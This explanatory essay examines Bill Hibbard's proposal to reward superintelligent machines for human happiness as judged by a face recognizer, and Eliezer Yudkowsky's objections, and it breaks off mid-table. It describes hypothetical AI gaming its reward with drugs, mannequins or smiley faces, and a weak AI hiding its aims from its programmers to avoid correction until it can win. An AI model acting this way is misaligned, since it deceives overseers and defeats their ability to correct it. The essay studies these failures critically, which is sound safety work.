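# Can reinforcement learning with a supervised reward signal produce friendly AI?

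## What was proposed, and what do the terms mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to act well without telling it how. The machine tries something, receives a number called the reward, and over many tries shifts its behavior toward whatever brings higher rewards. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested rewarding very intelligent machines for human happiness, as recognized by simpler machines that had already learned to tell happy people from unhappy ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "Friendly AI" for the goal both men shared, answered that a machine built this way would destroy the people it was supposed to serve. They argued by email in June 2006 without settling the question. It has become more practical since then, because the companies that build large language models now train them partly on rewards from a network that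 has learned to predict human approval, which is close to Hibbard's proposal but uses approval instead of happiness.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each step the machine, or agent, finds itself in some situation, the state. It takes an action, the state changes, and a reward arrives. The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy, and learning consists of changing the policy. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

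G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

Suppose a household machine looks after a hungry person. It can give them sweets, which please them at once but make them feel ill for the next three steps, or it can cook a meal, which pleases them a little now and more later.

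| Action | Reward now | Reward at each of the next three steps | Return if γ = 0.9 | Return if γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | +5 | −2 | 0.12 | 4.50 |
| Meal | +1 | +2 | 5.88 | 1.50 |

The patient machine cooks and the impatient one hands out sweets, even though the same person rewards both in the same way. The discount factor is therefore part of what the machine values. Hibbard later relied heavily on the discount factor.

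The machine has to learn this table from experience. It might begin by guessing 0 for both actions and, after each try, move that action's guess a tenth of the way toward the return it got. With γ at 0.9, one meal raises the guess for cooking to 0.59 and a second raises it to 1.12, while one bag of sweets raises the other guess only to 0.01. If the machine's policy is to take the action with the higher guess most of the time and occasionally try the other, it ends up cooking most of the time.

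Learning from rewards is harder when they arrive long after the actions that earned them. By the time a person feels ill from something the machine did, the machine may be sweeping the floor, and a learner that blames its latest action will learn not to sweep. Working out which earlier action earned a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. Hibbard thought it was the central difficulty in building a mind, and his answer was simulation. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* explains that the delay between a real act and its consequence may be long and unpredictable, but a brain can imagine the two together. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) includes a simulation model for this purpose among the parts of a learning process, along with the reward, the inputs, the outputs and the discount rate.

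The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into +5 or −2, and the reward signal is the number that reaches the learning process. The two are the same in a table on paper, but in a real kitchen something has to look at the person and produce the number, and it can produce the wrong one.

### Learning from labeled examples

Supervised learning is one way to build a happiness recognizer. People collect examples, such as photographs of faces, label each one "happy" or "unhappy", and let a program adjust its internal settings until its answers match the labels. They usually then test it on labeled photographs held back from training. In *Magical Categories*, a post that returns to Hibbard's proposal, Yudkowsky compared the labels to a shadow that the labeler's concept casts on a particular set of pictures. The program has to work back from the shadow to the concept.

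A supervised learner is shown the correct answer for every example, while a reinforcement learner gets only a score for what it did and isn't told what would have scored higher. The reinforcement learner's actions also change the situations it faces next, whereas a program that sorts photographs doesn't affect which photographs it sees next.

People label faces, and a recognizer learns from the labels to score new faces, giving, say, +0.8 to a broad smile and −0.6 to a frown. A second machine receives this score as its reward and learns to act so as to get more of it. Its reward depends on the score, not on whether anybody is happy. If the recognizer also gives +0.8 to the smile people put on for a photographer, training reinforces whatever produces that smile. Because the second machine acts in the world, it can also bring about faces, or things resembling faces, that were not among the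 labeled examples.

### The proposal of 2001

Hibbard made his suggestion in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*, which is published by SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The column normally covered visualization, but Hibbard said he changed the subject because the inventor Ray Kurzweil's keynote on machine intelligence had been popular at the group's conference the year before. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard thought that too optimistic and said about 100. But he expected the machines to have artificial brains millions or billions of times larger than human ones and to talk with billions of people at once, and he wanted to know what would keep them safe.

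The best-known answer at the time was the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942. In order of priority, they were: do not harm a human or let one come to harm, obey human orders, and protect yourself. Hibbard rejected this approach because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to apply them with judgment, as judges do in court. He compared constraining a machine by laws to building intelligence out of hand-written rules, as the designers of "expert systems" had tried to do, and said flatly that it does not work. He worried that the machine would act like a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. *Emotions Versus Laws*, his longer treatment of the same case, adds that there is no safeguard if the machines judge their own compliance, and that if humans judge it, the complexity of the cases will overwhelm them.

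Hibbard's alternative was to design the machine's values and let it learn its behavior. Any learner needs values that reinforce some behaviors over others. Hibbard called these values emotions, and in animals they include eating and avoiding pain. He proposed giving machines one primary emotion, "unconditional love for all humans", and described how to build it.

The first step is to build relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Next, the designers hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their "innate emotional values", so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has just done and human unhappiness discourages it. The recognizer is fixed from then on, so the more complex machine can learn a great deal about people without changing what counts as happiness for the purpose of reward.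 Finally, the machine learns to forecast human happiness and treats the forecast itself as a value. Hibbard pointed out that investors already used learning programs in a similar way to forecast the prices of securities. Measures such as health and wealth could serve in the same way as happiness.

Hibbard wrote in the longer paper that the first step "should not be difficult". He did not commit to a learning algorithm in either that paper or the column, or describe a test that the recognizer would have to pass before anyone hard-wired it. Much of the later dispute arose from these omissions.

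Hibbard warned of one danger in his own scheme. Designers should not reduce the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that could reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people. If three people's happiness is 8, 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average is 6, but it rises to 8 if the third person dies. His model was instead a mother's love for her children. She values each child and puts her effort where one needs it.

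Taken literally, the warning is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a single number as its reward at every step. It makes more sense as a warning about how to compute that number, and Hibbard had no formula for it in 2001.

The column contains other restrictions that its critics seldom mention. The machines must have no values in their own interest, because people could not follow their thinking well enough to resolve a conflict. They should not want human company for its own sake, only to be company that people want. The longer paper relaxes this slightly. A machine will develop some interests of its own, such as improving its simulations, but Hibbard considered these safe because they derive from the wish to serve people and stay subordinate to it. He also wanted the law to require all this, as it requires safety features in cars and household chemicals.

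### The revision of 2004

Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard dropped the hard-wiring. Hibbard conceded that supervised learning could produce a fixed recognizer, but argued that it would be safer for the recognizer to keep learning because the world changes, and intelligent machines will change it faster.

The new design has two sets of learning processes that run together. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the humans it currently recognizes agree with it. The second learns how to act in the world, and is reinforced by human happiness as judged by what the first has learned so far. If people began wearing artificial faces, the recognizer in the 2001 design would keep applying what it had learned from real faces. The recognizer in the 2004 design could learn from the people wearing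 them that it was misreading them, provided it still counted them as human. It might not, because the recognizer determines who counts as human, and its training depends on agreement from those it counts. Hibbard gave no rule for how this circular process should start. He noted that people live with something similar, since they care about others' expressions and are always relearning how to read them.

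Hibbard also filled in some of the missing formula. The machine should weight long-term happiness heavily, so that it does not provide immediate pleasure that leads to later misery. In the kitchen example, this means choosing 0.9 over 0.2. Unhappiness should probably count for much more than happiness, so that the machine focuses on the people who are worst off. The dead should stay in the calculation at the maximally unhappy value. The three people at 8, 8 and 2 then become 8, 8 and 0 when the third dies, and the average falls from 6 to 5.33, which removes the incentive to kill, at least in that case. If a person is already at the bottom of the scale, their death leaves the average unchanged. In the 2005 paper, Hibbard called inconsolably unhappy people "a complex issue", which he hoped the power of the machines would make disappear.

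The 2005 paper also redefined happiness as long-term life satisfaction and allowed machines to add to their own computing resources only when their simulations predicted that doing so would produce a net gain in human happiness. This limit was meant to stop machines from taking resources that people need in order to make slightly better predictions. Hibbard regarded all such details as provisional because he thought the values of powerful machines were a political matter that an informed public should settle. Otherwise, he thought, companies would build machines that valued profit, and governments would build machines that valued power.

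### What "supervised" meant

The word "supervised" also caused confusion. In an email to Yudkowsky on 15 June 2006, headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard explained that his 2001 paper had used "supervised learning" to mean reinforcement learning in which the reinforcement comes from external trainers rather than an internal encoding. He said he had not meant neural networks or any particular algorithm, because nobody yet knew which algorithms intelligence needs.

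Hibbard's clarification is a little odd as an account of the column. The copy on his website does not contain the phrase "supervised learning". The 2004 paper does use it, in the ordinary sense of learning from labeled examples, and Hibbard seems to have meant the same thing when he disowned "supervised learning of hard-wired values" in his previous message to Yudkowsky. A hard-wired recognizer is also about as internal as an encoding can be once somebody has installed it. Still, the clarification shows that he cared about the standard of success coming from people. He considered how the machine learns to meet that standard a separate and open question. Summarizing the dispute in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called reinforcement learning simply a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Yudkowsky suspected that such a wide definition could accommodate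 any counterexample.

A supervised reward signal is a reward that comes from people, either directly, when human trainers judge what the machine does, or indirectly, when a model trained on their judgments supplies the reward. A human trainer who sees the machine do something absurd can withhold the reward, but a trained model has only what it learned from earlier judgments, unless people keep correcting it. Hibbard's 2001 design uses a trained model that is then frozen, while his 2004 design tries to keep people involved.

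### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" dates from the same year as the column. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document from June of that year, used it to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term covers systems at that level and any level beyond it. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because these would fail as it improved.

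"Friendly" here describes how the system behaves toward people. It does not require any particular design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship, so a machine that learned from human happiness could qualify if it benefited people. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not specified exactly which behavior is friendly. His quick summary for human readers included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

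*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) objected to the document well before Yudkowsky objected to the column. Hibbard argued that the document defined friendliness in a way that only an already superintelligent AI could work out, and that it let "programmers", in practice whoever employed them, choose the machine's values until then. He also thought the document mistakenly treated intelligence as reasoning about probabilities, when sensory experience and reinforcement learning were fundamental. By 2006 Yudkowsky no longer stood by the document's ideas, but the term "Friendly AI" remained in use.

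### How a column became the standard example

Hibbard joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center in 1978 and spent 26 years there working on software that let scientists look at their data, according to a profile in the university's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*. One of his programs, Vis5D, turned numerical weather simulations into interactive three-dimensional animations (ACM SIGGRAPH, *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*). He had been interested in artificial intelligence since the 1960s, but in his list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he describes the 2001 column as his first publication about intelligent machines. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

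In 2006 Yudkowsky posted for comment a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The draft quoted Hibbard's passage about happiness recognizers and asked whether a machine wired to such a recognizer would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the editors had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he criticized. Most people who held this one had expressed it in conversation or on mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to hold a hasty email to the standard of a publication. So he read Hibbard's book online and then searched his articles for a citable version of the same idea. He said he found it in "a peer-reviewed AI journal", but the piece describes itself as a column in a graphics publication.

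Hibbard had opened the email exchange the day before by asking that the criticism address his 2004 design instead. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 versions. He also preferred the 2001 paragraph because it explains the whole idea to an outsider, which nothing in the later paper does. He offered to add a footnote and a link to Hibbard's response.

The older version is the one that spread. Yudkowsky opened *Magical Categories* with it in 2008, and writers on the same forum were still linking to that post in 2025. In September 2012, Hibbard published a note on the error his column contained, and that December the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for a paper on AI safety. In 2006, though, he was not conceding an error. He wanted Yudkowsky to say whether he was claiming that a machine trained by reinforcement must fail to be intelligent, or that it could be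 intelligent but must fail to be friendly.

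## Is a machine that takes tiny smiley faces for happiness unintelligent or unfriendly?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued about this in May 2003, on two mailing lists for people interested in advanced AI. Hibbard, who had posted his criticisms of Yudkowsky's guidelines there, worried mainly that companies and governments would give powerful machines selfish values. Yudkowsky replied on 10 May that he worried more about accidents. He argued that somebody with enough computing power might "brute-force" an intelligent machine without understanding it, but that nobody could make one friendly that way. People who fought over which values to give an AI were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", he said, because the machine would not end up with the values they thought they had given it.

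Hibbard answered the next day that designers should make an AI's reasoning accurate and otherwise leave its thoughts alone, because its values should keep it safe. Those values could start as simple measures of human happiness and grow richer through learning, as a baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later for much else. One of Yudkowsky's guidelines required an AI to model the process that created it and judge which parts of that process were valid. Hibbard thought any sufficiently intelligent brain would do this, so not doing it would be "a failure of intelligence rather than a failure of safety". In 2006 he used the same distinction to argue against the smiley-face example.

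### Drugs and mannequins

Hibbard wanted machines to value happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language, with experts on human behavior training the recognizer. Yudkowsky gave his first counterexamples on 29 May 2003, in a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day. Yudkowsky objected that this value would be satisfied by "euphoride", apparently an imaginary drug that makes people blissful, or by quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work well until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight.

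The drug and the mannequins are different problems. A machine that fills the world with mannequins has a recognizer that misclassifies them as people. But drugged people really do smile and sound happy, so a recognizer that never misclassified a face could still reward drugging everybody.

Hibbard answered both objections together. He wrote that a tight loop between a stimulus and a response "has nothing to do with intelligence", and that an intelligent mind simulates the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model would connect happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He used himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, which he called a simple, grounded value, yet his model of the world never led him to think of drugging her or replacing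 her with a doll and a tape recording.

This works against a machine that can't think ahead, but less well against one that can, because a model good enough to predict that friends and freedom make people sound happy will also predict that a tape recorder can produce the sound. Hibbard's example suggests that he cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, since the tape would have satisfied him if he had valued only the sound. He could reply that the caring grew out of simple rewards like the sound, and perhaps it did. But he would then need a reason to expect the same in a machine without a human brain, and he only asserted that it would happen in "any truly intelligent AI".

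He did have one good counterargument, that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any definition of values that rests on things a machine can observe. Yudkowsky had admitted on 10 May that his own theory was incomplete. He said a finished version could mention only physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations the AI could perform. So Yudkowsky also needed an observable basis for friendliness, and he had not explained how his would avoid the mannequins.

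### The tank detector

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), then in draft, distinguishes two ways of getting a friendly AI wrong. One is philosophical failure, which means aiming at the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who believes that communism makes people happy and builds an AI to implement it. An AI that learns can correct its programmers' mistakes about astronomy, but this one can't drop communism when it turns out to make people miserable, because the programmer built in the decision to implement communism and left out the goal of making people happy.

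A technical failure happens when the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does, "though it faithfully executes as you programmed it". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay on the dispute, quotes this phrase from the chapter. Yudkowsky's example was Hibbard's paragraph about happiness recognizers, and he used a story about tanks to explain what was wrong with it.

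In the story, the US Army wants to use a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal weights, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, until it gets all 100 right. They have kept back another 100 photographs to test it, and the network gets those right as well. Then the Pentagon runs its own tests, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. The test photographs could not expose the mistake because they had the same difference in weather.

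The story about the neural net and the tanks is probably not true. Yudkowsky warned in *Magical Categories* that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story back to 1992, finds that they differ on almost everything, including the decade and whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood. The weather also varies, and in the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the photographs with tanks are the sunny ones.

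In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, he had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had checked. The best guess in the essay is that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. An earlier report from the same project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

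Real classifiers do pick up incidental features of their training photographs, but usually with milder results than in the tank story. The same essay describes a 2011 experiment in which a program trained to recognize cars in one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% accuracy when tested on cars from another. Another system recognized horses by a copyright watermark. The essay concludes that the tank story exaggerates a real problem.

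I don't think this does much damage to Yudkowsky's argument, which needed only an illustration.

A classifier that is right about most photographs can still be useful, because nobody is choosing the photographs to fool it. But a machine rewarded according to the classifier's score has an incentive to find whatever scores highest, which can include things the classifier gets wrong.

In the chapter's account of its galaxy of smiley faces, a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might put a tiny smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. A machine that took its values from this network would appear to work while it was weak, because it could then get smiles only by doing what its makers wanted.

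### The dilemma and the six conditions

Hibbard protested on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed the army's kind of neural network. He added that by the time anybody could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer that was more accurate than any human and would not mistake tiny smiley faces for happiness.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He argued that the mistake looks stupid only compared with what the programmers had in mind. The AI also can't look over its code and hand it back if it is wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." On better implementations, he objected that Hibbard had not produced an algorithm that avoided the problem. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky wrote, he could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and call the choice of program an implementation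 issue.

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning had to fail at intelligence, or whether it could succeed at intelligence and still have to fail at friendliness. Hibbard classed the tank detector as a failure of intelligence. He thought the smiley-face case mixed the two failures, since the system was generally intelligent but had an absurdly unintelligent part for recognizing people. In his public *Reply to AIRisk*, he argued more sharply that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

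Those assumptions are compatible in the 2001 design because its recognizer is frozen. The complex machine can become far more intelligent while the recognizer stays the same, and nothing in the design lets the machine's new knowledge change the score. The recognizer would misidentify happiness and the machine as a whole would be unfriendly, so Hibbard's two options don't exclude each other.

His charge has more force against the 2004 design, in which the recognizer keeps learning. If Yudkowsky had no general proof, Hibbard said, he should at least describe a failure in a scenario that met six conditions:

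1. The machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how to do so as people change.
2. It gives the dead the maximally unhappy value, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to increase or decrease their number.
4. It weights unhappiness more than happiness, so that it concentrates on unhappy people.
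5. It develops models of all humans and of what produces long-term happiness in each.
6. It models how people interact and how this affects each person's happiness.

A failure in any weaker scenario would show only that Yudkowsky had needed the weaker scenario.

The conditions are not quite consistent. In the earlier example, two living people at 8 and a dead person at 0 have an average happiness of 5.33. Adding a living person at 6 raises the average to 5.5. Because the dead count as maximally unhappy, almost any additional living person raises the average, so the machine does have a motive to increase the number of people, at least while they live. Condition 5 also depends on what happiness means, which Hibbard soon discussed with Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber to one of the lists.

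Yudkowsky made neither objection. He dismissed the whole list as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and criticized only the wording of the first condition. He wrote that "As accurately as any human" suggests that the right answer is in the data, and that it would be better to say the machine must "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed that this was better. But with the new wording, condition 1 assumes that Hibbard already has the recognizer that Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to build. Yudkowsky had good reason to refuse it as a ground rule, but it was still fair to ask whether a machine with such a recognizer would be safe, and he didn't answer that question in 2006.

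### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky replied to the dilemma on 12 June. He thought that what he called reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence, but for now he was discussing a failure of friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling person. An ordinary neural network could too. Two different photographs are different strings of 1s and 0s, so a program can tell them apart just by checking whether the strings are equal.

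Classifying photographs is another matter, because a photograph carries no tag that marks it as a good example. Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the tank story. Suppose the researchers had wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and found that the network had learned to detect tanks. The labels would have been just as correct and the network would have looked just as stupid, so which rule counts as the mistake depends on what the researchers wanted.

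In his worked example, an AI learns from 15 labeled items. Three human smiles are positive, and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) are negative. The AI then grows into a superintelligence and meets 18 new items: two human smiles, three smiley faces, three dogs, three cats, two boats, three galaxies and two nanofactories, which build things at a molecular scale. Each can be positive or negative, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to label them. All are logically compatible with the original 15 labels, since none of the new items appeared in training.

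Most of those labelings are silly, and would have the machine treat one dog as a smile and the next as a dog. Suppose that it treats things of the same kind alike. The training labels then settle the human smiles, dogs, cats and boats, but they leave three kinds open, which gives 2³ = 8 labelings. Yudkowsky compared two of them:

| Kind of item | Label in training | What people want | What Yudkowsky feared |
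|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | + | + | + |
| Dog, cat, boat | − | − | − |
| Galaxy, nanofactory | none | − | − |
| Smiley face | none | − | + |

The choice has to come from the learner's prior, meaning whatever makes it favor some rules over others before it sees any examples. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that "anything shaped like a smile" is three times as likely to be the right rule as "a smiling human face". Both rules predict all 15 labels perfectly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of how well the two rules predicted the labels:

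odds after training = 3 × (1 ÷ 1) = 3

A million more photographs of dogs and smiling people would leave the odds at 3, and a faster computer would only reach the same odds sooner. This is why Yudkowsky wrote that "You cannot throw computing power at this problem." But a single smiley face with a negative label would reduce the odds to zero, because the first rule predicts the wrong label for it.

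In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to separate smiley faces from human ones. This works if somebody thinks of including smiley faces in the training data, but a superintelligence could make many other things that nobody had thought of. Suppose the recognizer has a 99% chance of being right about each new kind of thing, independently of the others, and the machine can make 500 new kinds. Its chance of being right about all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In reality the errors would probably not be independent, and a mistake matters only if the misclassified thing scores higher than happy people do. Even so, good average accuracy is clearly not enough.

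The example shows that neither the labels nor the machine's intelligence guarantees the classification people want. It can't show that the machine will choose the wrong one, because that depends on the machine's prior, and a learner might start with odds of a thousand to one against the smile-shape rule. Yudkowsky made both claims. On 6 June he said he was arguing that Hibbard's proposal does destroy the world, but on 12 June he wrote of a "danger" that the AI would classify the new items differently. He never discussed the priors of the machines people would actually build, which he needed to do to support the stronger claim.

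### Who makes the corrections?

People correct a child who calls a drawing a person, and they could correct a machine in the same way. Yudkowsky objected on 6 June that a young AI can't tile the galaxy with smiley faces, so it never receives the frown that would teach it not to. Once it is a superintelligence, he wrote, the vast number of smiley faces outweighs people's frantic frowns. If a frown scores −0.6 and a smiley face +0.8, and the machine adds up the scores, then a little over six billion smiley faces outweigh the frowns of eight billion people.

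A machine with some foresight might also deliberately avoid correction. Yudkowsky hinted at this in 2003 when he described a machine that waits until it can win. A commenter on *Magical Categories* explained how a weak AI that wanted smiles could refrain from producing them in disturbing ways to convince its programmers that it had understood what they meant.

Hibbard suggested on 7 June that a superintelligence might correct itself even if it had a hard-wired recognizer. It might understand that people would be happier if they could change their physical form and still have the machine recognize them as human, and then modify itself accordingly. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was putting himself in the machine's shoes and using his own brain to predict what it would do.

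Yudkowsky (2006), the August draft of the chapter, draws a comic parallel with old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive. If told that an insect would prefer other insects, the artist might reply that an advanced insect would re-engineer itself to like soft skin. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Similarly, a machine whose recognizer excludes people with new bodies has no reason to start including them, unless doing so scores well under its current recognizer. Hibbard's machine might have such a reason, because the prospect of a new body could make the people it still recognizes happier. That would not solve the problem of the smiley faces, because they already score well.

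### Learning to agree with people

Hibbard made his best argument in his last message, on 15 June. People constantly rely on agreeing about categories, and they agree well enough to understand each other. If a sufficiently intelligent mind is rewarded for agreeing with people about categories, it will learn to classify as they do. There will be borderline cases, but a tiny smiley face isn't one of them, since practically everybody agrees that it isn't human.

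In the other half of his dilemma, Hibbard argued that if Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, then friendliness was irrelevant: "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." This assumes that a machine must be intelligent in Hibbard's full sense before it can do harm. It also depends on what counts as reinforcement learning, which the two men did not agree on.

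The argument from agreement addresses the gap in the 15 labels. A machine that keeps asking people about new cases will eventually ask about smiley faces, and the answer will rule out the smile-shape rule. But the machine still has to recognize agreement. Yudkowsky had raised this problem three days earlier, when he replaced the smiley faces with "tiny molecular speakers" chirping "Yes! Good job!" In the 2004 design, agreement from humans teaches the machine what happiness is. If the machine counts the speakers as humans agreeing with it, it can produce more agreement by making more speakers, and the speakers will determine what it counts as happiness.

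In his last message, Hibbard quoted the passage about the speakers and replied only that he had never said neural networks were the right algorithm for intelligence. Replying that people would also agree that a speaker isn't a person would not have resolved the difficulty, because the machine would have to recognize that agreement too. He never explained how the machine would tell real agreement from an imitation before it had learned from real agreement what a human is.

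Children learn what a smile is from a limited number of examples and some correction, without confusing people with speakers. Yudkowsky also left open why a machine couldn't do the same, though the August draft offers a possible reason. All humans share nearly the same brain design, while artificial minds could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. A child would then generalize as its teachers do because it has the same kind of brain, and a machine might not. The Dreyfus brothers drew much the same conclusion from the tank story in 1992, when they wrote that a network must share the brain's architecture and socialization to share "our sense of appropriate generalization". This explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about how learning systems behave, and neither side in the exchange produced an experiment that tested it.

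### *Magical Categories*

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Magical Categories* in August 2008 with a larger example. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. If a concept is any way of dividing all those images into positive and negative, there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ concepts. A learner with no prior preference among them would need a label for every possible image before it could settle on a concept.

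If each pixel is black or white, there are 16 possible two-by-two images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts, or ways to divide those images into examples and non-examples. Labeling an image halves the number of concepts that remain. After 15 images have been labeled, two concepts are left, and they disagree about the last image. Any learner that does more than memorize its examples must therefore prefer some concepts to others. Yudkowsky called these preferences inductive bias and pointed out that they may not match what the user has in mind. Even learners that work well face this problem, so the enormous number of possible concepts doesn't make the smiley-face error more likely.

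More importantly, the post gives a reason to expect trouble with happiness in particular. Yudkowsky called happiness an "unnatural category", one whose boundary depends on people's values. Somebody sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint, but the same person would reject a painted smile as the goal of a superintelligence. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the judgment, which a label of "smile" or "not a smile" doesn't record.

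New technology makes this harder. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who breathed on her own but depended on a feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach an AI whether removing the tube was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece faced such a case. Such cases also limit Hibbard's argument from consensus, because people agree about smiley faces but disagreed about Schiavo. A superintelligence would create many more cases on which no consensus exists yet.

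Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard had underestimated how complicated the concept was, because people apply their values to borderline cases without noticing. He also thought that Hibbard had wrongly assumed that a superintelligence would not extend "smile" to molecular smiley faces, since it would be stupid for Hibbard to do so. Yudkowsky named the general error the fallacy of magical categories, which means using a simple word such as "good" or "happy" as if it already contained all the information the machine needs. He compared it to training a neural network on winning and losing chess games and expecting it to produce winning ones.

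He concluded that Friendly AI requires something other than learning from human-labeled examples, but he left the alternative for later. His email of 12 June had pointed toward his own idea of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which asks how people would want to classify things if they knew more and thought faster. Neither text explains how to get that information into a machine, so *Magical Categories* is much stronger as a criticism of Hibbard than as a case for an alternative.

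Near the end, Yudkowsky supposed that the recognizer works. It accepts every human facial expression that Hibbard would call a smile and rejects all others. A superintelligence with this recognizer, Yudkowsky wrote, would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. The classification is correct, but the designers chose smiles when they wanted happiness. In the terms of Yudkowsky's chapter, that looks more like a philosophical failure than a technical one.

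The example of the copied faces is a more gruesome version of the 2003 drug example. It avoids Hibbard's charge of contradictory assumptions because it doesn't limit how intelligent the machine can be. But it does not meet his six conditions. By 2005 he had defined happiness as long-term life satisfaction, which a detached face doesn't have. Yudkowsky's only response to the 2004 design was a new version of the speakers example, in which the machine mass-produces things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

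Some readers who accepted the general point disliked the example. One commenter found it extremely implausible that a machine would tile the universe with smiley faces, and preferred the example of a machine that puts a drug in the water supply to make everybody profoundly content. Shane Legg, who had worked with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter on a formal measure of machine intelligence, agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad idea. But he thought that intelligence requires being able to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. "It's not that stupid", he wrote. He added that it could still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal.

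## If a machine understands what people want, will it want the same?

Like Legg, Hibbard thought that a superintelligent machine would understand the difference between happy faces and happy people. He argued along these lines in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), public letters he exchanged from April to July with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's.

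Hibbard thought the institute was too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He argued that people are good at learning what those close to them value, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. Human values are also part of the world, so a machine that models the world accurately will model them too. He concluded that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser mostly agreed about what such a machine could learn, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation".

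### Three places for the same knowledge

Knowledge of what people want can be in a machine's world model, its reward function or its policy. The world model predicts what will happen, including what people will say and feel. The reward function scores the results, but the policy may pursue something the reward function doesn't describe.

Suppose a face recognizer supplies the kitchen machine's reward, and the machine can either cook a meal or slip the person a drug that makes them blissful.

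| Action | Prediction of the world model | Score from the recognizer |
|---|---|---|
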